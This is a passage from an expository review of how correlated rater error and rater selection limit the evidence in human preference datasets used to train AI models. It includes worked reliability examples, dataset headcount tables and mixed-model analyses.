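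None of these corrections accounts for shared error. Artstein and Poesio explain that the chance model assumes independent raters, so it multiplies one rater's probability of using a label by the other's. Any agreement beyond that product counts as real, whatever caused it. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026), a paper on AI in education, notes that raters who measure students' engagement by whether they raise their hands can agree perfectly and still miss most of what engagement means.

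### Two worlds with the same votes

Suppose that each item has two responses, one of them correct, and that the correct response comes first on half the items. Five raters vote on each item. In world A, each rater independently picks the correct response with probability 0.84. In world B, each rater independently picks the longer response with probability 0.84, and the longer response is correct on 70% of items, whether it comes first or second.

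In world A, two raters agree if both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 0.84² + 0.16², or 73%, of items. In world B, they agree if both follow length or both go against it, which also happens on 73% of items. Each response position gets half the votes, so chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.46 in both worlds.

The full pattern of votes is also the same in both worlds. The raters are unanimous on 42% of items, split four to one on 40% and split three to two on 18%. The patterns match because, in both worlds, each vote matches a hidden fact about the item with probability 0.84. In world A the fact is which response is correct, and in world B it is which response is longer.

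A rater in world B is right when they follow length and length is a good guide (0.7 × 0.84), or when they go against length and length is misleading (0.3 × 0.16). Together these cases cover 63.6% of items, compared with 84% in world A. The majority of five raters matches the hidden fact on 96.8% of items, which is also its accuracy in world A. In world B the majority is right on only 68.7% of items (0.7 × 0.968 + 0.3 × 0.032).

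As in the previous section, the error correlation is the variance of accuracy across items divided by the variance of one rater's errors. In world B, accuracy is 0.84 on 70% of items and 0.16 on the rest, so its variance is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.68², or 0.097. The variance of one rater's errors is 0.636 × 0.364, so the error correlation is 0.42. Five raters with that correlation provide as much information as 1.9 independent ones.

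| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise agreement | 73% | 73% |
| Kappa | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| One rater right | 84% | 63.6% |
| Majority of five right | 96.8% | 68.7% |
| Error correlation | 0 | 0.42 |
| Effective number of raters | 5 | 1.9 |

Keeping only the unanimous items would not help in world B, where the verdicts on those items are right 70% of the time, compared with 99.97% in world A.

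No statistic calculated from the votes alone can distinguish these worlds, because the votes have the same distribution in both. The same ambiguity affects models that infer hidden factors from labels, which a later section covers. To tell the worlds apart, a developer needs other information, such as the correct answers to 50 items. The majority would be right on about 48 of them in world A and 34 in world B. The developer could also measure the length of the responses, since raters choose the longer one on 84% of items in world B and 63.6% in world A, but this check works only for a cue that the developer has thought of.

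### What reliability measures

Researchers often defend noisy labels by pointing out that an average is more reliable than a single rating. The Spearman–Brown formula, from the previous section, predicts by how much. One can see what the formula treats as signal by writing rater j's label on item i as

y_ij = μ + t_i + s_i + e_ij

Here t_i reflects the truth about the item, s_i is an error that all the raters share, and e_ij is the rater's own noise. Let these parts be uncorrelated, with variances σ_t², σ_s² and σ_e². Averaging over k raters divides only the noise by k:

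Average-rating ICC = (σ_t² + σ_s²) / (σ_t² + σ_s² + σ_e²/k)

Dividing the numerator and denominator by the total variance of a single label turns this into the Spearman–Brown formula. The shared error is in the numerator alongside the truth, so the formula counts it as signal. As k grows, the reliability approaches 1 even if σ_t² is zero. The share of the average's variance that comes from the truth approaches σ_t²/(σ_t² + σ_s²), and hiring more raters from the same pool can't raise it above that limit.

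Wong and Paritosh (2022) argue in *k-Rater Reliability* that researchers who use averaged labels should report the reliability of the averages. They define k-rater reliability as the chance-corrected agreement between repeated sets of aggregate ratings. Researchers can measure it directly by collecting the labels twice, combining k ratings per item in each set, and comparing the results.

Wong and Paritosh twice repeated the data collection for WordSim-353, a dataset in which 13 people scored how similar the words in 353 pairs are. Each time, they collected 13 scores per pair from a new set of raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Alpha was 0.574 between single ratings and 0.940 between averages of 13. The Spearman–Brown formula predicted nearly the same increase in alpha, as more ratings are averaged, from only two ratings per pair. For datasets that have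 not been replicated, they suggest using the average-rating ICC or resampling the existing ratings, which gave 0.950 and 0.953 for the original data.

These results show that another 13 people from the same source would give nearly the same averages. That is useful to anyone who wants to reproduce the dataset, but it doesn't show that the averages measure similarity of meaning. If most people score "coffee" and "cup" as similar because the words often occur together, a second panel will do the same.

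The two worlds show how far reliability and accuracy can separate:

| Raters (k) | Reliability of the average, both worlds | Majority right, world A | Majority right, world B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 84.0% | 63.6% |
| 5 | 0.81 | 96.8% | 68.7% |
| 13 | 0.92 | 99.8% | 69.9% |
| 25 | 0.96 | over 99.9% | 70.0% |

Collecting the labels again would not reveal the problem, because two separate panels of five would reach the same majority verdict on 94% of items in either scenario. If length indicated the correct label on only 40% of items, adding raters would make the labels less accurate. One rater would be right on 43% of items and the majority of five on 41%, while reliability would rise exactly as before.

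Broukhim and colleagues found that average scores were reliable among people who read responses and among people who heard them, but often favored different responses. They took 100 prompts from PRISM and had some raters read the responses while others heard a synthetic voice speak them. With about nine raters per response, the reliability of the average score was 0.74 for text and 0.81 for audio. But the same response had the higher average in both groups for only 53 of the 100 prompts. Longer responses got higher scores in both groups, especially among readers, so a preference for length contributed to the reliability of both sets of scores. Some of the mismatch is probably noise, because many pairs were nearly tied and agreement between the groups rose when the researchers counted only clear winners. The reliability figures also describe scores for single responses, which can be more reliable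 than the difference in score between two responses to the same prompt.

### How developers raise agreement

Training makes raters apply the same rule more consistently. Suppose it raises the probability that a rater follows the rule from 0.84 to 0.95 in both worlds. Pairwise agreement then rises from 73% to about 90%. In world A, each rater's accuracy also rises to 95%. In world B, accuracy rises only from 63.6% to 68%, while the error correlation rises from 0.42 to 0.78 and the effective number of raters falls from 1.9 to 1.2. Training that taught raters to disregard length could instead turn world B into world A, and agreement might not change.

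Changing a labelling task to raise agreement can make the labels a worse measure of what researchers want to study. Harvey and colleagues interviewed ten researchers who had worked on labelling projects. One had coded trial transcripts for gender stereotypes and found that researchers disagreed about how to count remarks broken up by interruptions. The team increased agreement by coding longer passages, but then a remark that lawyers repeated three times counted only once, even though repetition probably affects a jury. Several interviewees knew that agreement doesn't guarantee correctness but pursued it because they expected reviewers to demand it.

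Discussion has a more direct effect. If five raters in world A adopt whatever the first speaker thinks, they agree on every item and are right on 84%, so their five labels provide no more evidence than one. If they vote privately first and then all adopt the majority view, they are right on 96.8%, but their unanimity adds no evidence beyond the five private votes. For this reason Artstein requires raters to work from written guidelines without discussing cases while a team tests reliability. Artstein also describes how teams usually develop guidelines, by testing agreement and revising the guidelines until agreement is high enough. This procedure is good at removing ambiguity, but it stops once raters agree enough, whether the reading they share is right or wrong.

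Recent preference datasets use both methods. *Reward Lightning* (2026) describes 64,390 pairs of videos that five professional raters scored. The team repeated a quality-control step until agreement stabilized, and only then measured the final kappa on 1,000 pairs. *IF-RewardBench* (2026), a test for AI models that judge how well other models follow instructions, had 22 raters who refined the labelling rules together. It reports a kappa of 0.67 between two raters at first, and 0.87 after raters had cross-checked and corrected the labels. The second figure compares raters with the final labels, which their own checks had helped to produce, so it can't show how well separate judgments would match.

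Developers can also remove raters who often disagree with the others. Suppose a pool has eight raters who follow length, as in world B, and two who report the truth with probability 0.84. The two accurate raters agree with the others on only 59% of items, so a rule that drops the raters with the lowest agreement removes them. Average pairwise agreement rises from 68% to 73%, while average accuracy falls from 68% to 64%. If instead the eight raters report the truth and the other two guess, the same rule raises average accuracy from 77% to 84%. Agreement rises in both cases, so the developer can't tell from the rise which case applies.

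Scale AI engaged about 1,000 raters to label HelpSteer2 for Nvidia. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports that kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after quality checks. The checks included at least two human reviews of every label, and the removal of labels from raters whom Scale AI distrusted or who consistently disagreed with others. Scale AI and the researchers excluded about half of the labels. Some of the increase in kappa probably came from catching careless work, but removing dissenters would have raised it even if every rater had been careful.

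*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) collected labels from three to five raters per item and kept the three closest to each other, dropping the item if even those were far apart. If five raters had only chosen between two responses, at least three would always have matched, so this rule would have produced perfect agreement even if they chose at random. The effect is weaker here because raters also recorded how strong their preference was, but agreement among the retained labels still comes partly from the selection. Treating the three labels as separate evidence would therefore overstate how much information the dataset contains.

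*Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) recommends finding out why raters disagree before filtering out labels, and improving the guidelines in preference to filtering. A developer who keeps the discarded labels can at least check later whether the dissenters were right.

### What agreement does show

Agreement does limit how careless individual raters can be. When two raters disagree about an item with one correct answer, at least one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 27% of items, their average error rate must be at least 13.5%, whatever the cause of the errors. If their noise is independent and equally frequent, each rater departs from whatever they have in common on 16% of items at 73% agreement, and on less than 3% at 95% agreement. At 95% agreement, further raters from the same pool would add little, and the developer would learn more by checking some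 labels against trusted answers.

This limit applies to the average item and can hide large differences between items. Artstein describes a study in which four people rated the coherence of a computer character's replies. Alpha was 0.79 both overall and for direct answers, but only 0.10 for evasive replies, which made up about half the data. The overall figure stayed high because the raters agreed that evasive replies were less coherent than direct ones, even though they barely agreed on which evasive replies were more coherent than others.

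Artstein calls reliability necessary but not sufficient for correct labels. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) says that standard agreement measures are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a high-quality dataset. These positions are compatible because single labels that are mostly noise can't be accurate, but their average can be. Gordon's experiment with weights is an example.

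Low agreement is therefore no reason to discard a dataset, but it doesn't prove that the raters are independent. Suppose five raters always choose the longer response and five always choose the shorter one. Average pairwise agreement is 44%, which is below chance, but anyone who knows one rater's vote can predict the other nine. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found a milder form of this pattern among three experts who rated AI responses about mental health. The single-rating ICC was only 0.27, but when one expert scored a response high, the others systematically scored it low. The paper attributes this to different views about what an AI system should do for people in distress.

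Raters can share a habit even when their agreement is close to zero, and in a large pool even a weak shared habit matters, as the previous section showed. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (Sadab and Sakhawat, 2026), three Bangla speakers scored emoji summaries from eight AI models. Each pair of raters had a correlation of about 0.17, which Sadab and Sakhawat first reported as low but positive agreement. But correlation ignores how generous each rater is, and the raters' average scores ranged from 2.9 to 4.4 out of 5. Alpha, which counts those differences as disagreement, was 0.01. Yet two of the three raters gave higher scores to summaries with more emojis, and one of the two did so strongly. The number of emojis accounted for 79% of the variation between the models' average scores.

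## Who supplied the labels in published preference datasets

Researchers can't tell from votes alone whether raters share errors, so they also need to know who the raters were. A dataset's paper may report how many people gave labels, how they divided the work, which vendor recruited them and where they live. These details limit how much independent evidence the labels can hold, though they don't measure dependence directly. How a developer releases the labels determines whether anyone else can measure that dependence.

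### Labels and headcounts

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes how OpenAI collected comparisons of summaries, mostly of Reddit posts. InstructGPT followed in 2022, the same year Anthropic published its data on helpful and harmless responses. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced Community Alignment, a dataset in five languages, and compared its size with PRISM's. The newest dataset in the table is PLURAL (2026), which AI models wrote from people's survey answers.

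| Dataset | Labels | Raters | Labels per rater | Raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summaries | 64,709 comparisons | at least 21 | at most 3,081 on average | usually 1 |
| InstructGPT | 33,207 rankings | about 40 | about 830 on average | usually 1 |
| Anthropic helpful and harmless | about 162,000 comparisons | at least 143 | perhaps 6,500 for each of the busiest 20 | 1 |
| MultiPref | 41,844 comparisons | 227 | 184 on average | 4 |
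| PRISM | 27,172 comparisons | 1,500 | median 19 | 1 |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 choices | 3,603 | median 67 | at least 10 on 2,582 prompts |
| PLURAL | about 500,000 synthetic comparisons | 2,000 survey respondents | about 250 | 1 |

Some of the headcounts are minimums because they count only raters who took part in a survey. This applies to Anthropic's 143 raters and to OpenAI's 21 summary raters. OpenAI's survey was voluntary, so its team was probably larger.

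The label counts aren't fully comparable either. Community Alignment's raters chose the best of four responses. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) splits each choice into three pairs, each matching the chosen response with a rejected one, so 3,144 choices become 9,432 comparisons. Splitting the whole dataset this way would produce 700,000 comparisons but add no human judgments.

Prompts can also come in clusters, with several written by the same person. Customers wrote 26,584 of the prompts for which InstructGPT's raters ranked responses. Ouyang and colleagues report an average of 5.35 prompts per customer, which implies about 5,000 customers. The raters wrote the other 6,623 prompts themselves.

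### The busiest workers at Anthropic

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected its data. Workers held open-ended conversations with a model and chose between two responses at each turn. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons.

Anthropic vetted only its most prolific workers, roughly 20 people who together accounted for about 80% of the data. It judged them mainly by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, then made a list of "select" Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) workers and kept working with them for the rest of the project. The paper gives no date for these figures. Because Anthropic used them to choose the select workers, they probably describe an early stage of the project and may not hold for the finished dataset.

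The later data also came largely from a small group of around 30 select workers who regularly received the high-priority tasks. About half came from MTurk and half from the freelancing site Upwork, but the MTurk workers usually supplied 80–85% of the group's comparisons in a given week, partly because Anthropic paid them by the task. The paper also reports that 80% of the whole dataset came from MTurk, which is separate from the share supplied by the 20 busiest workers.

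*Cultivating Pluralism* lists 115 raters for Anthropic's dataset. Anthropic's demographic survey covered the same number of general workers, plus 28 select workers. If the figure comes from the survey, it leaves out the select workers, who probably supplied most of the labels.

Select workers also shared a source of advice, because Anthropic gave them daily guidance in the chat channel where they discussed hard cases. However, Anthropic did not remove workers for disagreeing about which response was better, and its researchers agreed with the workers on only about 63% of comparisons. OpenAI selected its raters partly for agreement with its researchers, so its pools may share more of the researchers' leanings. For InstructGPT, the guideline was 75% agreement, both on comparisons and on flagging sensitive text.

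### Weighting raters by their workload

A simple headcount gives someone who labelled ten items as much weight as someone who labelled 10,000. The workload-weighted number of raters corrects this. If m is a rater's number of labels, it is

(Σm)² / Σm²

where both sums run over all raters. When everyone does the same amount of work, the result equals the headcount, and any inequality lowers it. It is the total number of labels divided by ν_rater, the workload figure from the earlier discussion of unequal workloads. It also equals 1/Σ(share²), where a share is one rater's fraction of all the labels.

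For Anthropic's data, suppose that 20 workers supplied exactly 80% of the labels. The sum of their squared shares is smallest if each supplied 4%, which gives 20 × 0.04², or 0.032. The remaining workers add almost nothing to the sum if there were many of them splitting the other 20%. The workload-weighted number of workers is therefore at most 1/0.032, or about 31, although at least 143 people took part. It would be lower if the top 20 supplied unequal shares. For example, it would be about 23 if five of them supplied 8% each and the other fifteen split another 40% equally.

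By the same calculation, if 15 of the select workers supplied 80% of the group's comparisons and the other 15 supplied 20%, the 30 workers count as at most 22.

An exact figure requires the full distribution of workloads, which is public for the Netflix film ratings that Owen analysed. The 480,189 customers count as about 155,500 when weighted by workload. Weighting would probably reduce PRISM's count of raters much less. Their mean workload was 18 comparisons and their median was 19, so a few very busy people can't have dominated the dataset as much as they did at Anthropic.

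This number treats different raters as independent. It accounts for one person giving many labels but ignores what that person has in common with colleagues. To include this, let K be the workload-weighted number and let ρ be the correlation between any two raters' leanings. By the earlier formula for correlated raters, with K in place of the headcount, the effective number of raters is

K / [1 + (K − 1)ρ]

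If the correlation between raters (ρ) is 0.1, 31 raters count as 7.8 independent ones and 1,500 raters with equal workloads count as 9.9, so a pool almost fifty times as large would be only slightly more informative. If ρ is 0.02, the two pools count as 19 and 48. How much a developer gains by recruiting more people depends on ρ, which can't be calculated from headcounts and workloads.

An extreme case is *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), which took 100 respondents from each of 20 countries in a large values survey. For each respondent, AI models turned groups of related answers into realistic prompts, each with one response that fitted the person's answers and one that didn't. Each respondent contributed about the same number of comparisons, so the workload-weighted number of respondents is close to 2,000. But only three AI models wrote the prompts and responses, and if one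 of them misreads a survey question, the mistake can affect hundreds of respondents' comparisons.

The conversion preserved most of the differences between countries. In a test on five countries, a classifier identified a respondent's country 89% of the time from the original survey answers and 78% of the time from the synthetic comparisons, compared with 20% for guessing. Agarwal and colleagues also had the models write five comparisons at a time from the same answers, keeping the underlying values fixed. Those five are variations on one opinion, so they should not count as five separate pieces of evidence about the respondent.

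### Vendors and countries

Early preference datasets often relied on a single vendor. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (OpenAI, 2019) obtained its labels from Scale AI. The paper calls it "perilous" to evaluate a model with raters from the same vendor that supplied its training labels. A good result shows that the model learned to please those raters, who may have habits that other people don't share.

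OpenAI recruited raters for the 2020 summaries through Scale, Upwork and another labelling service, Lionbridge. The raters from these three sources may not be three separate pools, because they all went through the same training, in which they learned which summaries the researchers had chosen and why. They also discussed hard comparisons with each other in a shared chat room. Of the 21 who answered the survey, 45% were American and 30% Filipino.

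Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI hired InstructGPT's raters through Upwork and Scale AI, and most lived in the United States or Southeast Asia. The researchers kept the team small so that they could communicate closely with raters who did the task full-time. To check whether the model had learned only these raters' preferences, they hired a second group that had supplied no training data and had not passed the screening test. The second group also clearly preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3.

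In a related test, Ouyang and colleagues divided the original raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the remaining group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the raters they were trained on. Individual quirks therefore explain little of what the reward models learned. These tests can't rule out habits common to the vendors' workers, because the second set of raters came from the same vendors.

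Some projects deliberately recruit raters from a narrow population. In DeepMind's *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), every rater lived in the United Kingdom and spoke English as a first language. Such a pool can represent British English speakers reasonably well, but adding more raters from it would not show what people elsewhere prefer.

PRISM recruited much more widely. Its participants lived in 38 countries, according to *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). The 75 countries mentioned in descriptions of the dataset are countries of birth. British and American participants are overrepresented because PRISM included larger samples meant to be representative of those two countries. In most regions outside Europe, one or two countries supplied most of the participants.

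*PRISM-X* (2026) went back to the same 1,500 people, and 530 took part again. They lived in 32 countries, but 127 were in the United Kingdom and 120 in the United States. Applying the workload formula to the number of participants in each country reduces the 32 countries to seven or eight. If people in the same country share tastes, this smaller number better reflects how widely the sample covers national differences.

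Community Alignment has more than twice as many raters as PRISM, but they come from only five countries: the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The raters were recruited through one data-labelling platform and completed a training phase. The researchers balanced age, gender and ethnicity within each country for a subset of 2,215 raters. This makes each national sample in the subset more representative in those respects, but it can't remove any habit that the platform's training gave to everyone.

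Chatbot Arena has no hired raters, so its voters don't share an employer or a training course. But visitors choose whether and how often to vote, and the sample that *From Preference Data to Personalization* studied was effectively all in English. Volunteers produced OpenAssistant, another public dataset, which is in several languages but mostly English and Spanish.

### Which labels can be traced to a rater

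To measure shared errors, an outside researcher needs a dataset in which several raters labeled the same items and each rater has a stable code. The overlap shows how often raters depart from the target together. The codes show whether the same raters do so repeatedly and how unevenly the work was divided.

Anthropic's dataset doesn't show which rater gave each label, so nobody can check from the released data whether a few workers supplied most of them. Even with rater codes, it would be hard to separate raters' preferences from the effects of the items they judged, because each worker judged responses only in their own conversations. A worker who seems to prefer long answers may just be asking questions that need them.

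PRISM includes codes that identify its raters, and *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) used them to study how 1,394 raters scored responses. Researchers can use the codes to see, for example, that some people give higher scores than others. But because each prompt has only one rater, they can't check whether two people make the same mistake on the same item. Raj points out that the usual training method discards the codes.

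Publishing demographic details would not be an adequate substitute for publishing codes. Raj tested whether age, gender, region, education, politics or English fluency predicted how PRISM's raters used the scale. Only gender was clearly associated with a rater's baseline score, and it accounted for about 2% of the variation.

Unlike PRISM, HelpSteer2 had several people score each response. Xu and colleagues note that Nvidia first released only the mean scores and added the individual ones later. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) used such individual scores to estimate how divided raters were on each comparison, keeping only comparisons with at least two labels. Estimating how the same two people behave across many items would also require stable rater codes, which PRISM has but HelpSteer2 lacks. Raj grouped HelpSteer2's scores by prompt instead of by rater, and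 grouped OpenAssistant's data by author.

MultiPref and Community Alignment both include rater codes and items judged by several raters. *Cultivating Pluralism* presents Community Alignment as the first general preference dataset in which several raters judged the same prompts, although MultiPref already had four raters per item. Community Alignment has more raters per item where its raters overlap, with at least ten on each of 2,582 shared prompts. These prompts account for at least 25,820 choices, or 11% of the total. The rest of the dataset provides much less information about whether raters err together.

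Even a small overlap in the comparisons raters judge can provide evidence about whether they err independently. OpenAI gave most summary comparisons to one rater but took 10–20% of each rater's work from a shared pool. On comparisons that enough raters had judged, a single rater agreed with the researchers 72% of the time and the majority of three agreed 77% of the time. If each rater had disagreed with the researchers independently, with the same probability on every comparison, the majority would have agreed 81% of the time. The lower observed rate suggests that raters tended to disagree with the researchers on the same comparisons. Some of those disagreements may have been due to the researchers' own mistakes, since researchers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

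### The assumed correlation in the rater-state paper

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give a hypothetical example in which 1,000 raters are worth about 48 independent ones. It assumes clusters of 200 raters, one label from each person, and an ICC by cluster of 0.1. Nobody has directly measured this ICC among RLHF raters. The paper cites research in which people from the same cluster gave similar answers, particularly on attitudes and sensitive topics, but it is unknown whether raters comparing AI responses do the same.

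The result depends heavily on the assumed correlation. With the same clusters, the 1,000 raters would be equivalent to 334 independent ones at an ICC of 0.01 and 25 at an ICC of 0.2. The calculation also assumes one label per person, whereas raters in the table's datasets typically gave dozens or thousands.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that sustained strain could make raters' labels correlated by leading them to prefer responses that offer immediate comfort and validation. Raters might bring the strain from other work for the same vendor, such as labelling violent material, or develop it while comparing responses about abuse and self-harm. Most of the evidence for such strain comes from content moderation, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present its effect on preference labels only as a hypothesis.

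If the effect exists, training could magnify it. In the paper's example, strain raises the share of labels favouring the more comforting response from 50% to 53%, which adds about 0.12 to that response's lead in reward. Ideal optimization would multiply the odds that the model gives this response instead of the other by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model. With a λ of 0.1, a value chosen here for illustration, the odds would more than triple.

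Rater codes and timestamps would help test the hypothesis. If it is correct, a rater's choices should drift during long sessions, and raters at the same vendor should shift together when the rules change or the share of distressing prompts rises. Without codes, an analyst can look only for changes in the overall pattern of labels by date or topic. Stable labels, after accounting for changes in prompts, models and instructions, would count against the hypothesis. The most direct test is whether a rater's preference for validating responses grows with exposure to distressing content, but only developers and vendors hold the records needed to run it.

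OpenAI's summary project included a simple check for drift in its raters' standards. Most batches contained some comparisons between summaries from a baseline model and summaries written by people. A change in how often raters preferred one to the other would have suggested drift. *Learning to summarize* reports that the rate stayed roughly constant. This is evidence against a large shift over time in that team, but the check would not have detected a leaning that the raters had from the beginning.

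## Studies that separate rater variance from item variance

If a dataset has rater codes and several raters per item, an analyst can estimate how much labels vary from rater to rater and from item to item. The usual tool is a crossed random-effects model, which treats the raters and items as samples from larger populations. "Crossed" means that each rater judges many items and each item has many raters. The analyst then uses the estimated variances in the earlier design-effect formula for crossed data.

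### Fitting a logistic model to preference labels

Suppose raters compare responses from models A and B on many prompts. Code each label as 1 if the rater chose model A's response and 0 otherwise. Because probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, the analyst works with log odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], which have no limits. An even chance has log odds of 0, and a 73% chance has log odds of 1. For item i and rater a, the model is

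log odds of choosing model A = β₀ + u_i + v_a

Here β₀ is the overall preference for model A. The item effect u_i shifts every rater's choice on item i, and the rater effect v_a shifts rater a's choice on every item. In the model, u_i and v_a are normally distributed with mean zero and variances σ_item² and σ_rater².

To fit the model, software searches for the β₀ and the two variances that make the recorded labels most probable. This requires averaging over all possible values of the item and rater effects. No exact formula exists for that average, so programs often use the Laplace approximation, which replaces the function with a normal curve around its peak. In the lme4 package for the statistics language R, the whole model takes one line:

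`glmer(choice ~ 1 + (1 | item) + (1 | rater), family = binomial)`

The two variances are not yet ICCs, because the total must also include the unpredictability of a single choice. One can imagine that each rater has a hidden strength of preference, β₀ + u_i + v_a + ε, and chooses model A whenever it is above zero. This reproduces the logistic model if ε follows the standard logistic distribution, whose variance is π²/3, or about 3.29. On this hidden scale, usually called the latent scale,

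ICC by rater = σ_rater² / (σ_rater² + σ_item² + π²/3)

ICC by item = σ_item² / (σ_rater² + σ_item² + π²/3)

The meaning of the rater variance depends on how the analyst codes the labels. If 1 means "chose model A", the variance measures how much raters differ in their tendency to choose that model. If 1 means "chose the first response", the variance measures how much raters differ in their tendency to choose whichever response comes first.

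### Seven readers and 60 pairs of stories

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) fitted this model to judgments of paired short stories. One story in each pair was by a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem before answering, and the other was by a model without that training. Twenty pairs compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, 20 compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o, and another 20 compared GPT-5 set to reason for longer with GPT-4o. Seven English and psychology students from one university each judged every pair on five qualities, such as empathy and engagement, and gave an overall preference. Each of the six questions was fitted separately for each of the three matchups, giving 18 fits of 140 judgments each.

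Rater variance exceeded pair variance in 12 of the 18 fits, with medians of 0.38 for raters and 0.28 for pairs. A rater variance of 0.38 is a standard deviation of 0.62 in log odds. If the average reader were equally likely to choose either model, a reader one standard deviation towards the reasoning model would choose it 65% of the time.

These medians give a rough idea of how much information one comparison holds. The total latent variance is 0.38 + 0.28 + 3.29, or 3.95, so the ICC is about 0.10 by rater and 0.07 by pair. Each rater judged 20 pairs and each pair had seven raters, so the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.096 + 6 × 0.071, or about 3.3. The 140 judgments are then worth about 43 independent ones. The same calculation for individual fits gives very different results:

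| Fit | Pair variance | Rater variance | Design effect | Effective judgments (of 140) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medians of all 18 fits | 0.28 | 0.38 | 3.3 | 43 |
| DeepSeek, overall preference | 0.30 | 0.22 | 2.6 | 54 |
| GPT-5 (standard), overall preference | 0 | 0.49 | 3.5 | 40 |
| GPT-5 (longer reasoning), authenticity | 0.30 | 1.02 | 5.6 | 25 |
| DeepSeek, provoking emotion | 0 | 0.04 | 1.2 | 114 |

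The figure of 43 is approximate. The two medians come from different fits, so there may be no single comparison with both values. Seven people are also too few to estimate the variance between people precisely. In six fits, the estimated pair variance was exactly zero, more likely because the sample was small than because all the pairs were equally easy to judge.

The design-effect formula applies to averages of the recorded 0s and 1s, but these ICCs describe the latent scale. If the choices split about evenly, the same variances correspond to ICCs of about 0.07 by rater and 0.05 by pair on the recorded scale. The design effect is then 2.7, and the 140 judgments are worth about 51 independent ones. On either scale, more than half of the apparent information is lost, mostly because of differences between raters.

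Readers chose GPT-5 over GPT-4o in 60% of the overall judgments at the standard setting. If all 140 judgments were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 52% to 68%, and GPT-5 would seem better. The mixed model's interval runs from 43% to 78%, so the result is inconclusive.

The study also resampled the story pairs alone, and GPT-5 won overall in at least 99.9% of the resamples at both settings. But every resample contained the same seven readers, so this near-certainty applies only to them. Across the 18 fits, resampling pairs gave ten intervals that excluded an even split, compared with five from resampling readers and five from the mixed model.

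### Interviewer effects and generalizability theory

Survey researchers faced the same problem with interviewers decades earlier. Two interviewers can get different answers to the same question because they probe differently or because respondents react differently to them. In India in the 1940s, the statistician P. C. Mahalanobis gave each interviewer a random part of the sample, so any difference between interviewers' averages beyond chance had to come from the interviewers and not from the people they visited.

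In a 1962 study of attitude questions, Kish found ICCs by interviewer that mostly lay between 0 and 0.07. Even small ICCs matter when each interviewer questions dozens of people. With an ICC of 0.02 and 50 interviews each, the design effect is about 2. The same ICC would produce a larger design effect for raters who each label hundreds of items. As with interviewers, random assignment matters for raters, since one who receives only difficult items can look harsh.

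Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book on educational and psychological measurement, extends this approach to any number of sources of variation. The analyst names the object of measurement, meaning the people or things whose scores should differ, and calls the other sources of variation facets. A facet is random if its members are a sample from a larger universe, and fixed if the analyst cares only about the members in the study.

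*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025), a typical example, treats 30 students as the objects of measurement. Writing tasks and raters are random facets because others could have taken their place. In one analysis, the type of rater (human or AI) is a fixed facet because the study compares only those two types.

A generalizability study (G study) estimates the variance components from existing data. A decision study (D study) then uses them to predict how reliable the scores would be with different numbers of raters or tasks. The logistic model for stories is a simple G study with two random facets, raters and pairs.

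### Would another panel rank the systems the same way?

Whether raters are treated as a fixed or a random facet can reverse a conclusion, as it did in Sadab and Sakhawat's study of emoji summaries. Three Bangla speakers each scored eight AI systems' summaries of 290 sentences, giving 6,960 scores with none missing. An analysis of variance gives each source of variation a mean square, and the ratio of two mean squares is called F. Treating raters as fixed means dividing the systems' mean square (11.85) by the residual's (0.64), which gives an F of 18.6. That value would be almost impossible if the systems were equally good. Treating raters as random means dividing instead by the mean square for the system-by-rater interaction (20.25), which gives an F of 0.59 and no evidence of a difference between the systems.

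The interaction measures how far raters differ in which systems they favour. One can see why it matters by writing out what each mean square estimates, leaving aside a smaller term for systems that suit particular sentences:

| Source | What the mean square estimates |
|---|---|
| Systems | σ_e² + 290σ_sr² + 870σ_s² |
| System-by-rater interaction | σ_e² + 290σ_sr² |
| Residual | σ_e² |

Here σ_s² is the variance between the systems' true averages in the population of raters, σ_sr² is the variance from raters' personal preferences among the systems, and σ_e² is the remaining noise. If the systems are equally good, σ_s² is zero, but the systems' mean square still exceeds the residual's because three raters' preferences don't cancel out. Adding sentences widens this gap because it measures those three raters' preferences more precisely. The systems' mean square should still be about equal to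 the interaction's, so comparing these two tests whether the systems differ by more than chance in selecting the raters would explain.

The mean squares imply a σ_sr² of about 0.068, so a rater's liking for a particular system typically differs from the average by 0.26 points on the five-point scale. If eight systems were equally good, the choice of three raters alone would produce a gap of about 0.43 points between the highest and lowest average scores, which is larger than the actual gap of 0.34 points.

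Comparisons between pairs of systems show the same contrast. Tests that treated sentences as the independent units found significant differences in 19 of the 28 pairs, while tests that treated raters as the units found none. All three raters agreed on which system was better in only five pairs, fewer than the roughly seven expected by chance. Removing one rater changed which system ranked first in two of the three cases, and Claude 3 Haiku's rank ranged from first to last depending on which rater was removed.

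The F of 18.6 would be appropriate if only these three people's opinions mattered. A developer who wants to know what Bangla speakers in general prefer needs the F of 0.59. Three raters are too few to detect moderate differences, so the lower F doesn't show that the systems are equally good.

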